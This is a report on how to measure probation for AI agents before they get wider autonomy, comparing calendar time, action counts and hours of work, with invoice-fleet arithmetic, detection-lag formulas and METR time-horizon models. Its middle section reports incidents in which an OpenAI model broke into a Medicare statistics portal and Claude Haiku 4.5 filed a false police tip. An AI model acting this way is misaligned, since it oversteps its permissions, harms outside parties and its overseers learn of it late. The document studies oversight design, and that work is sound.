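# Calendar time versus action volume as the unit of a probation period for AI agents

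## What a probation period measures and why agents upset the unit

A probation period is a trial with limited powers, after which an employer confirms a new employee, holds them back or removes them. Organisations that use AI agents now face much the same decision. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans work and carries it out through tools, such as searching a database or sending a payment. An agent that starts by drafting payments for a person to release may, if it does well, get permission to release them itself. The organisation has to decide how much good work is enough for that permission, and what unit to measure it in.

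Employers mostly measure people's probation in months and have little reason to consider another unit. For AI agents the choice of unit matters, because a group of them can do years of human work in a few days, while a wrong payment may still take weeks to discover.

### Probation and staged autonomy

An interview or a test shows an employer only part of what a person can do. Probation also lets the employer watch the person do the job. A 1978 US Senate report called probation in the civil service "an extension of the examining process", and Ezell, then acting director of the Office of Personnel Management, repeated the phrase to federal agencies in *Initial Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* (2025). *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices* (Merit Systems Protection Board, 2019) called a properly used probation period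 one of the most valid predictors of future success for new supervisors and managers.

Agencies seem to find it hard to use probation properly. The Board found that only about 7 in every 1,000 new federal supervisors failed probation in fiscal year 2016. It took this as a sign that agencies rarely act against unsuccessful supervisors, though it could also mean that they choose their supervisors well. An agency used to be able to confirm an employee by doing nothing, but under the rules that Ezell was explaining, the job ends with the probation period unless the agency certifies in the last 30 days that keeping the person serves the public interest.

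The counterpart for agents is staged autonomy, in which an AI agent receives wider permissions in steps, each depending on its record at the previous one. A promotion rule is the set of conditions an agent must meet to move up a step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define the steps, or levels, by the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A trial requires that separation because a company must be able to keep a capable agent at a low level while monitoring it.

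Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a detailed promotion rule for an agent that holds a separate level for each skill. The agent first only observes, then drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It can move up from drafting only if the share of outputs that a person had to correct in its latest window of N consecutive outputs is below a fixed threshold and below the share three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. The system demotes the agent without approval when the correction rate climbs too high or the agent receives inputs too unlike familiar ones.

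In both probation and staged autonomy, someone watches a candidate work under restrictions and, if little goes wrong, concludes that little will go wrong with fewer restrictions. To draw that conclusion, they need a track record, which is the logged history of what the person or agent did and how it turned out. The record has to be long enough that a serious fault would probably have appeared.

Organisations arguably have to rely more on an agent's record than on an employee's. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists safeguards on a trusted employee, including supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing a career over misconduct. Some safeguards have software equivalents. For example, separation of duties can become a second, independent approval. But Shajari argues that agents do not respond to career incentives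 or face penalties as people do, and that organisations cannot assume an agent will recognise an exceptional case and hold back.

However, a company can withdraw an agent's permissions more easily than it can dismiss a confirmed employee, and Shajari's scheme treats authority as reversible. It reduces an agent's authority when the evidence behind it stops applying, either because someone changed the model, its instructions or its tools, or because the agent's surroundings changed. Being able to withdraw permissions might justify promoting an agent on less evidence than a permanent appointment would need, but only if the company would learn of trouble early enough for the withdrawal to help.

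### The exposure unit

An exposure unit is the unit an organisation uses to measure a track record, such as days, hours, tasks or decisions. It is the denominator of a failure rate. An action, which engineers also call a tool call, is one step an agent takes through a tool, such as editing a file or sending a payment. A task is a complete piece of work, usually made up of many actions.

A new clerk at a hypothetical company that processes invoices for other firms handles 40 a day, so a six-month probation of 125 working days covers about 5,000. If the clerk gets two of them wrong, that is one failure in three months, one in 500 hours of work at eight hours a day, or one in 2,500 invoices. As long as the clerk keeps working at the same pace, all three rates predict the same number of future failures, so the company can write "six months" into the contract without deciding which rate it means.

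Published schemes for staged autonomy use different units. Weber and Taneja count outputs. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes an "authority ladder" for personal AI agents, requires verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles, so the amount of evidence in a cycle depends on how much the agent does between reviews. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, uses a set of test scores. An agent gets a level of autonomy for one class of task when its scores are good enough and loses it automatically when they slip, as they might after the underlying model is upgraded.

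Official guidance is less specific about the unit. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended deploying agents in phases, with access and autonomy growing step by step. Organisations are to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen access and autonomy or roll them back, but the recommendation doesn't specify a unit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests staging a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach.

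IMDA's example is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services. In October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers two AI coding assistants for use on low-risk systems, without connections to outside tools. It then built controls such as central logging, tested them against attacks and fixed early problems. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the assistants to developers elsewhere in government, with contractors to follow. IMDA's account doesn't mention any length of record that the assistants needed before this expansion. That may have been sensible for a tool that works beside a developer, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that pays invoices.

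### Why months work for people

A calendar period stands in for a body of work but doesn't directly measure how much work anyone did. For employees it is a decent proxy, for reasons so ordinary that nobody writes them down.

People in the same job work at similar speeds. If a company's slowest clerk processes 30 invoices a day and its fastest processes 60, a six-month probation covers between 3,750 and 7,500 invoices. That twofold difference hardly matters for judging whether someone can be trusted with the work.

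A clerk is also one person working in one place. The person whose record the company reviews is the one who will do the job afterwards, and the company cannot make 200 copies of a promising clerk over a weekend. Clerks also do their work in sequence, so the company can correct a mistake from the first month before the second month begins.

The supervisor works at about the same speed as the clerk. A supervisor who checks one invoice in eight reads five a day. If something seems off, the supervisor can walk over and ask about it before the clerk has processed many more.

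Even so, a probation period set in months sometimes fails to test an employee fully. Personnel chiefs at federal agencies told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that supervisors often make no decision about a new employee's performance during probation. Some supervisors do not know that the period is about to end, and others have not had time to observe the person in all critical areas of the job. An employee can also work for a year without meeting the kind of case that would expose a weakness, and more months of the same work would not provide one.

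### Irregular work under the US federal rule

Calendar time already fails as a stand-in for people who do not work regular hours, and the US government has had to write rules for them. The current rules are in part 11 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which President Trump created on 24 April 2025 through the executive order *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025). In the competitive service, which fills posts through open competition, the first year is a probationary period. In the excepted service, which hires outside that process, the equivalent "trial period" lasts one year for people with a hiring preference, mostly veterans, and two years for everyone else.

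Section 11.4(c) covers employees who work less than full time. For part-time employees, the period runs "on the basis of calendar time", as it does for full-time staff. Intermittent employees, who have no regular schedule, get one day of credit for "each day or part of a day in pay status", meaning a day for which the government pays them. They need 260 such days, or 520 where the two-year period applies. No one may finish "in less than 1 year of calendar time".

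The figure of 260 is the number of working days in a full-time year, 52 weeks of five days. Someone called in for two hours on each of 260 days completes the count with 520 hours of work, while a half-time employee has worked about 1,040 and a full-time employee about 2,080. The amount of observed work can therefore vary by a factor of four, which is workable because there is a natural limit to how much a person can work in a day. The one-year minimum matters for an intermittent employee who works seven days a week, who would reach 260 days in a little over eight months but would still have to wait for the anniversary.

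Other paragraphs of the same section adjust the count according to whether the agency could observe the employee. Unpaid absence counts for up to 22 workdays, and anything beyond that extends the period by the same amount. However, absence because of an injury at work or military duty counts in full, presumably out of fairness, since the agency learns nothing about the employee during that time. Earlier federal service counts only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work, with at most one break of up to 30 days.

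The Office of Personnel Management's regulation before 2025, in a version dating from 1995, already credited part-time and intermittent service in the same way, with 260 days and the same one-year floor. The office's final rule of August 2026, *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, is mainly about how dismissed probationers can appeal. Section 11.4 of the office's *Probationary and Trial Periods (Rule XI)* still had the same wording in September 2026, and only the sections on when a probationary period applies and how it ends carried a notice of amendment.

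So even for people, officials needed more than one unit once the work became irregular. (This report later returns to rules that require both time and volume, as a way of granting autonomy.) The federal version would not work for agents, though. If each of 200 running agents earned a day of credit for any part of a day, together they would pass 260 days on their second day, and the one-year minimum would be the only limit left.

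### The invoice fleet

Suppose the company gives the clerk's work to an AI agent and runs a fleet of 200 copies. Each copy is a running instance of the same model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). For now, the fleet prepares each payment and a person releases it. The company wants to know when it can let the fleet release payments on its own.

Each copy takes two minutes per invoice and works around the clock, so one copy processes 30 invoices an hour and the fleet processes 6,000. The fleet gets through 5,000 invoices, the clerk's entire probation, in 50 minutes. In 14 days it processes 2,016,000. A clerk who works 250 days a year processes 10,000 in that year, so the fleet's 14 days equal about 200 clerk-years of work.

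The speed of each copy explains little of this. The clerk spends 12 minutes on an invoice, and a copy is six times as fast. The copy also runs through nights and weekends, 168 hours a week against the clerk's 40, which multiplies the output by another 4.2. The remaining factor of 200 comes from copying, and the company can change it in an afternoon by starting more copies. Any fixed conversion between months of clerk work and hours of agent work would be out of date as soon as someone resized the fleet, so it can't make the calendar a reliable measure of volume.

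The three failure rates that agreed for the clerk no longer agree for the fleet. Suppose the fleet, like the clerk, gets one invoice in 2,500 wrong. The clerk's failures were three months apart, while the fleet's come every 25 minutes, or nearly 58 a day. The fleet is as good as the clerk when measured by the share of invoices that go wrong, but far worse when measured by the number of wrong payments the company has to repair each week, and the company probably cares about both.

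Progress through probation depends just as much on the unit. After a fortnight, the fleet has served one thirteenth of the clerk's six months by the calendar. It has served the clerk's 1,000 working hours 67 times over if the hours of all copies are counted, and the whole probation 403 times over if invoices are counted.

A single supervisor also can't keep up with the fleet. Checking one invoice in eight, as with the clerk, would mean reading 750 an hour. At a minute each, this would take 12 or 13 people at every hour of the day and night. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. If the company keeps one supervisor, that person can check perhaps 60 of the 6,000 invoices the fleet logs each hour.

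This affects promotion rules that count outputs. With N set to 100, the fleet would fill one of Weber and Taneja's windows every minute. Their rule looks back three windows, so the fleet could qualify for promotion in four minutes, while the clerk would need ten working days. In practice, the people who make the corrections would slow the fleet down, unless they began approving outputs without careful review. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped looking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewers too, with periodic planted checks.

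### The candidate units

The company could measure the fleet's probation in calendar time, as it does for the clerk. It could also use hours of work, which for an agent might mean the hours it ran or the hours a skilled person would have needed for the same output. Tasks and actions are the easiest to count because the log already contains them.

Probation can also be measured in contexts or consequential decisions, neither of which measures volume. A context is a kind of situation, such as a particular customer, software system or type of request, in which an agent tends to behave similarly. The fleet might handle a million invoices in a handful of contexts or in thousands. A consequential decision is an action that could do serious harm or cannot be undone, such as a large payment to a new bank account. Most invoices involve no such decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar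 distinction between permissions for routine, reversible tasks, where an agent's reputation score can earn it standing access, and permissions for high-stakes work, which should adapt to the risk.

For each of these units, the company needs to know what a clean record justifies believing, and about what future use. The future use is easy to forget. After fifty clean minutes, the fleet has processed as many invoices as the clerk, but all 5,000 may have come from one client on one morning, and the company is about to let the fleet pay every client's invoices.

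## Calendar time: what waiting shows and what it does not

A minimum probation of a few weeks would stop the company from promoting its fleet after those 50 clean minutes. It is also the easiest rule to write, because a week needs no definition. How much the company learns during that time depends on what the fleet does and how long its mistakes take to be discovered.

### Minimum stays in the Agentic Trust Framework

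In February 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a detailed calendar scheme that gives agents job titles. An Intern can only read data and report on it. A Junior recommends actions, and a person approves each one before it happens. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards. A Principal acts alone within its domain and passes on only unusual cases.

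An agent has to spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it can't become a Principal in less than 14 weeks. To be promoted, a Junior needs people to accept more than 95% of its recommendations, and a Senior needs accuracy above 99% and eight weeks without a critical incident. Every promotion also requires a security assessment, some evidence of business value and the approval of named people. Promotion to Principal adds adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent. A Principal loses its level automatically after any significant incident.

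The Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that adopted the framework after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges. The team's new agent spent two weeks reading operational data and writing summaries, all of which the team reviewed. For the next four weeks it proposed fixes, and people approved more than 95% of them unchanged. The account doesn't give the number of proposals, so the figure could mean 39 out of 40 or 3,900 out of 4,000.

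The invoice fleet, which prepares payments for a person to release, would be a Junior. It could apply for promotion after four weeks, by which time it would have prepared about four million invoices.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI developers have also started to use waits to decide when a new model may help build its successor. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a 14-day wait that starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities. During the wait, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called the wait an experiment that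 may grow longer.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes an industry-wide wait set by law. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei wants these waits to slow AI development. If AI models do more and more of the research that produces better models, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argued that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

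A speed limit of this kind works even if nobody learns anything while it lasts, but a probation period would be wasted if nobody learned anything from it. The same 14 days could serve either purpose, so whether a given wait is too short depends on what it is for.

### What the critics of the wait address

Most of the published criticism of Anthropic's wait is about speed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might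 add a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reaches similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates, which Lifland calls highly uncertain, assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the technique, but wants a longer one.

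The harshest response is Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days then add up to 84 days of delay. Gould and Bostock's lower figure of 37 days comes from a model in which research continues during the waits, so Häggström's assumption is deliberately generous to Amodei. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait alone.

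If these critics are right, a wait of 14 or even 60 days is a weak speed limit. Their calculations don't show whether 60 days is long enough to discover that a model is unsafe.

Two other proposals would use the wait to gather evidence. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the LessWrong author annawang (2026), would have a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The developer could then use that model only for safety testing until a fixed number of calendar days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. The number might have to rise because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving swarms of agents, very long tasks or memory, are hard to bring out in a short test.

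Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a developer to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel expects public use to help developers find and fix problems with the model's behaviour. The 90-day minimum does not exceed the top of Amodei's range, but a great many people would use the model during that time and would presumably try things that no tester had planned.

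A company may want an agent's minimum stay before promotion to provide both time to prepare and evidence that the agent is reliable. Under the Agentic Trust Framework, the company has at least 14 weeks to build logging, spending limits and a way to reverse payments before any agent acts alone. Those weeks are useful even if the company learns nothing from the agent's record. But the company shouldn't cite them as proof that the agent is reliable unless the agent worked during that time and someone checked the results.

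### Evidence that arrives at its own speed

The best argument for a calendar minimum is that some evidence doesn't arrive sooner when an agent works faster. If the fleet sends a supplier's money to the wrong account, the supplier notices only when the payment is overdue, and may send a reminder or two before anyone compares the bank details. A duplicate payment can go unnoticed until the client reconciles its accounts. Running 200 copies produces 200 times as many payments but doesn't shorten either delay.

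Two incidents in 2026 involved long delays of this sort. On 18 June an OpenAI model got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) pieces together what followed, using press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

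OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records (*OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, EconoTimes, 2026). But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach (*OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, ABC News, 2026).

In the other, smaller incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The police treated the tip as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026).

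If an agent had begun the framework's eight-week stay as a Senior on the day of the Medicare breach, it would have finished on 13 August, at about the time OpenAI discovered the breach and four weeks before Services Australia heard of it. If Services Australia had been deciding on the promotion, it would have seen a clean record. The relevant delay for a promotion therefore lasts until the people who decide on it learn of the breach.

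OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Time alone didn't expose it either, and without the review it might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Some conditions also occur only at certain times. An invoice fleet whose two-week probation runs from the 2nd to the 16th of the month hasn't operated during a month-end, when clients rush invoices through and correct earlier ones, or a year-end, or an August in which half the people who approve payments are on holiday. Replaying last December's invoices would test how the fleet handles the documents, but it couldn't show how suppliers and staff would have reacted to the fleet's actions.

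Attackers also need time. Someone trying to get the fleet to pay a false invoice must first learn that an agent reads the invoices, then send a few variations and see which ones it pays. Payment terms of 30 days slow each attempt. The company can find weaknesses sooner by hiring people to attack the fleet, much as the framework requires for Principals, although hired testers may not think of everything a motivated thief would.

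Investigations move at human speed too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, so nobody read it until 11 September. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. In 12 days, the invoice fleet would handle about 1.7 million invoices. A minimum stay at least gives people a chance to catch up before the agent gains new powers, although they can read only a limited number of invoices a day.

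### How much of the record is visible

The detection lag is the time between a failure and its discovery. If the company estimates the average lag, it can work out how much of the fleet's true record it can see at the end of a trial.

Suppose the trial lasts W days and failures are spread evenly over it. Suppose also that an undiscovered failure is equally likely to come to light on any given day. The lags then follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of L days. A failure on day t has W − t days left in which to surface, and the probability that it does so is 1 − e^(−(W − t)/L). Averaging this over the whole trial gives the share of failures that are visible on the last day:

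1 − (L/W)(1 − e^(−W/L))

Based on the two incidents, we can try a mean lag of 60 days, though two cases are far too few to estimate it. For a 14-day trial, e^(−14/60) is 0.79, so the second bracket is 0.21, and multiplying by 60/14 gives 0.89. This means 89% of the trial's failures are still hidden when it ends, and 11% are visible. The visible share rises to 20% for a 28-day trial, 35% for 56 days and 48% for 90 days.

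At an error rate of one payment in 2,500, the invoice fleet makes about 806 wrong payments in a fortnight. If the person who releases the payments misses all of them, the company knows of only about 87 on the last day. It then calculates a failure rate of one in 23,000, which makes the fleet look about nine times as reliable as it is.

The company could correct for this if it knew the mean lag, but averaging the lags it has observed would badly underestimate it. After a fortnight, the company can measure only the failures that have already surfaced. If the true mean is 60 days, those failures will have taken about four and a half days to surface on average. A manager who relied on that average would conclude that failures come to light quickly and that few remain to be found. To get a fair estimate, the company would have to follow a batch of old payments for several months.

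Real lags are also lumpier than the formula assumes. If every failure took exactly 60 days to surface, a trial of 14 or 56 days would show none, and a 90-day trial would show only those from its first 30 days, a third of the total. Monthly reconciliation has a similar effect, since no failures surface for weeks and then a batch appears at once.

The formula depends only on the ratio of W to L, so halving the lag helps as much as doubling the trial. The company could ask suppliers to confirm each payment when it arrives. If that cut the mean lag to a week, a 14-day trial would show 57% of its failures by the last day instead of 11%. Asking for confirmation is probably cheaper than waiting, and it would also limit the damage after the fleet is promoted.

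### Closing the count and keeping watch

A longer trial reveals a larger share of its failures, but the share grows slowly because the agent keeps causing new failures that nobody has had time to find. If a failure takes 60 days to find on average, the company would have to run the trial for 600 days to have found 90% of the failures by the last day.

It can do much better by stopping the count and continuing to watch. Suppose the company counts the invoices from the first W days and then allows a follow-up period of F days before it calculates the failure rate. No new failures enter the count during the follow-up, while the old ones continue to surface. The hidden share shrinks by a factor of e^(−F/L), so the visible share becomes:

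1 − (L/W)(1 − e^(−W/L)) × e^(−F/L)

With a mean lag of 60 days, a follow-up of the same length changes the picture as follows.

| Days of counted work | Failures visible on the last day | Failures visible 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11% | 67% |
| 28 | 20% | 71% |
| 56 | 35% | 76% |
| 90 | 48% | 81% |

Even the 14-day count with the follow-up shows a larger share of its failures than the 90-day count without the follow-up. If the company has 90 days in total, counting for 14 and watching for 76 would reveal 75% of the counted failures, compared with 48% if it counted for all 90. Reaching 90% would take 145 days with a 14-day count and 131 days of follow-up, compared with 600 days without follow-up.

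The fleet can keep preparing payments with its existing permissions during the follow-up. The company leaves the newer invoices out of the rate until they are old enough to judge, but it should still act if one of them goes badly wrong.

The same idea would fit inside the framework's eight weeks. If the company counted only invoices from the first four weeks and used the other four for follow-up, it would see about 50% of the failures in the counted invoices by the end, instead of 35%. It would have half as many invoices to judge by, which hardly matters for a fleet that processes a million a week but could matter a great deal for an agent that handles 20.

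A follow-up can't make up for conditions missing from the counted days. If the 14 days included no month-end, watching the invoices processed in that time for another 76 days won't show how the fleet handles one. The counted period has to cover the dates that matter, even if the fleet processes a large number of invoices long before then.

### Idle weeks and crowded weeks

An agent can also complete the required time while doing almost nothing. The framework's published criteria set no minimum number of actions. A Junior that makes one recommendation in four weeks, and has it accepted, has an acceptance rate of 100% and no incidents. It can meet the 99.5% availability requirement too, since an agent can be available without being given any work. The business-value gate might stop it, because the company has to calculate its return on investment before promoting a Junior. But one valuable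 recommendation could pass that gate while providing very little evidence of how good the next thousand would be.

Calendar time is an equally awkward measure for an agent that does little work. In four weeks, one agent might handle 100 invoices for a single small client while the fleet handles four million, yet both get the same credit under the framework. The federal rule for intermittent employees partly avoids this by counting only days in pay status, so days without work earn no credit.

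If a fixed period also requires zero incidents, a larger fleet is less likely to pass, even when every copy of the model is equally safe. Suppose one invoice in a million leads to a critical incident, whichever copy handles it. In the eight weeks of a Senior's stay, a single copy working around the clock processes about 40,000 invoices and has a 96% chance of finishing without an incident. A fleet of 200 processes about eight million invoices and would have eight incidents on average, so its chance of finishing without one is about 3 in 10,000.

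Both results come from the same model with the same reliability. The company may be right to refuse the fleet, because eight critical incidents in eight weeks is a lot of harm whatever the volume. But it should not conclude that the single copy is more trustworthy. If the company promoted the single copy and then started 199 more, it would have the fleet it refused. A manager could also get a good result by giving the agent less work during its probation.

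A calendar rule must also specify when the clock starts and what resets it. annawang proposes filing a hash with an auditor, which ties the waiting period to one exact set of weights, but leaves open whether a sufficiently similar version could inherit the time. The invoice company has the same problem if it switches to a newer model in week six. Restarting the clock would be safest, but a company that changes models every two months would then never get an agent through the framework's 14 weeks. Counting the earlier weeks would let the new model move up on the old model's record.

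## Hours of work: running time and human-equivalent time

Measuring probation in hours of work fixes one fault of calendar time, which gives an agent credit even when it is idle. But the company then has to say which hours it means. A fleet of agents, unlike a clerk, has different totals for elapsed time, the combined running time of its copies, and the time a person would have needed to do the same work.

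### One batch of invoices, three totals

The fleet's 200 copies process a batch of 6,000 invoices in one hour of clock time, which adds up to 200 hours of running time. A clerk would have needed 1,200 hours, so the batch counts as 1,200 human-equivalent hours.

Now suppose the company switches to a model that needs only one minute per invoice instead of two.

| Measure | Two minutes per invoice | One minute per invoice |
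|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Running time, all copies | 200 hours | 100 hours |
| Human-equivalent time | 1,200 hours | 1,200 hours |

The faster model accumulates half as many running hours for the same work. If the company required 1,000 running hours, the number the clerk works in six months, the slower model would qualify after 30,000 invoices and the faster one after 60,000. Either would reach that total in five hours of clock time. A copy that hangs for an hour while waiting for a database would also add an hour to the total.

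Running time also varies for reasons unrelated to the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend so much on who hosts the model and how the agent is set up. Running hours are still useful for estimating costs or measuring how long the copies held payment credentials that someone could steal.

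Published figures can be ambiguous about which hours they count. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents logged about 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every eight hours its researchers worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as three days' work for every day the researchers worked. The claim is striking if an agent-workday means the work a person does in a day. If it means eight hours of running time, a researcher could raise the figure by running four agents at once, as a growing share of them do, regardless of what the agents produced.

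### METR's time horizon

Counting human-equivalent hours requires knowing how long the work takes a person. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks in its test suite, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of the successful attempts and uses estimates where it has no reliable timing. METR then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. An agent with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

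Horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's task suite had few very long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people an estimated eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

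METR added longer tasks for its November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates.

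Errors in the human times carry over into the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would hardly change. The invoice company can time its own clerks, but they also work at different speeds. The batch of 6,000 invoices counts as 800 hours of work at the fastest clerk's pace and 1,600 at the slowest clerk's.

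A model's horizon on METR's tasks also may not apply to the company's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. By Faisal's account, Naam's horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make agents look worse than they are. But METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which is much shorter than a working week.

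### A constant risk of failure per hour

A horizon gives the success rate at one task length. To predict success at other lengths, the company needs to know how the hourly risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, that the agent has the same chance of failing in each hour, however far it has got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. Ord measures the hours in human time, so a faster agent doesn't get a lower hazard just by finishing sooner.

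If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its chance of success on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T)

For T = 10 hours, the success rate is 93% on one-hour tasks, 50% on ten-hour tasks and 6% on forty-hour tasks. Success would fall this way if tasks consisted of many steps, a failure at any step could end the attempt, and longer tasks had more steps.

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. So agents failed more often on short tasks than the model would predict from their 50% horizon.

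A Weibull curve allows for this by adding a shape parameter, κ:

2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The hazard is constant when κ = 1, falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. The table shows how much the value of κ matters for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

| Task length | Falling hazard (κ = 0.7) | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Rising hazard (κ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 93% | 98% |
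| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |

An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter, κ, between about 0.8 and 0.6. In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in February that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

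### Why the curve cannot settle it

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard never falls within any task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of two hours for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. Overall success on ten-hour tasks is 45%. A single constant hazard that gave the same 45% would give 20% at twenty hours, but the mixture gives 38%. The agent already fails almost all the hard tasks at ten hours, so doubling the length adds failures mainly on the easy ones.

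Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, because the agent has to work the same number of hours without failing. If the hazard rises during a task, two separate runs are more likely to both succeed than one long run, because each starts again at low risk. This comparison still works when tasks differ in difficulty.

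In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. In the older release, the results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising hazard. The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of five strong models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs launched in different batches, but none of ten did in a separate analysis limited to tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao also has to assume that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones, which can't be confirmed from the data.

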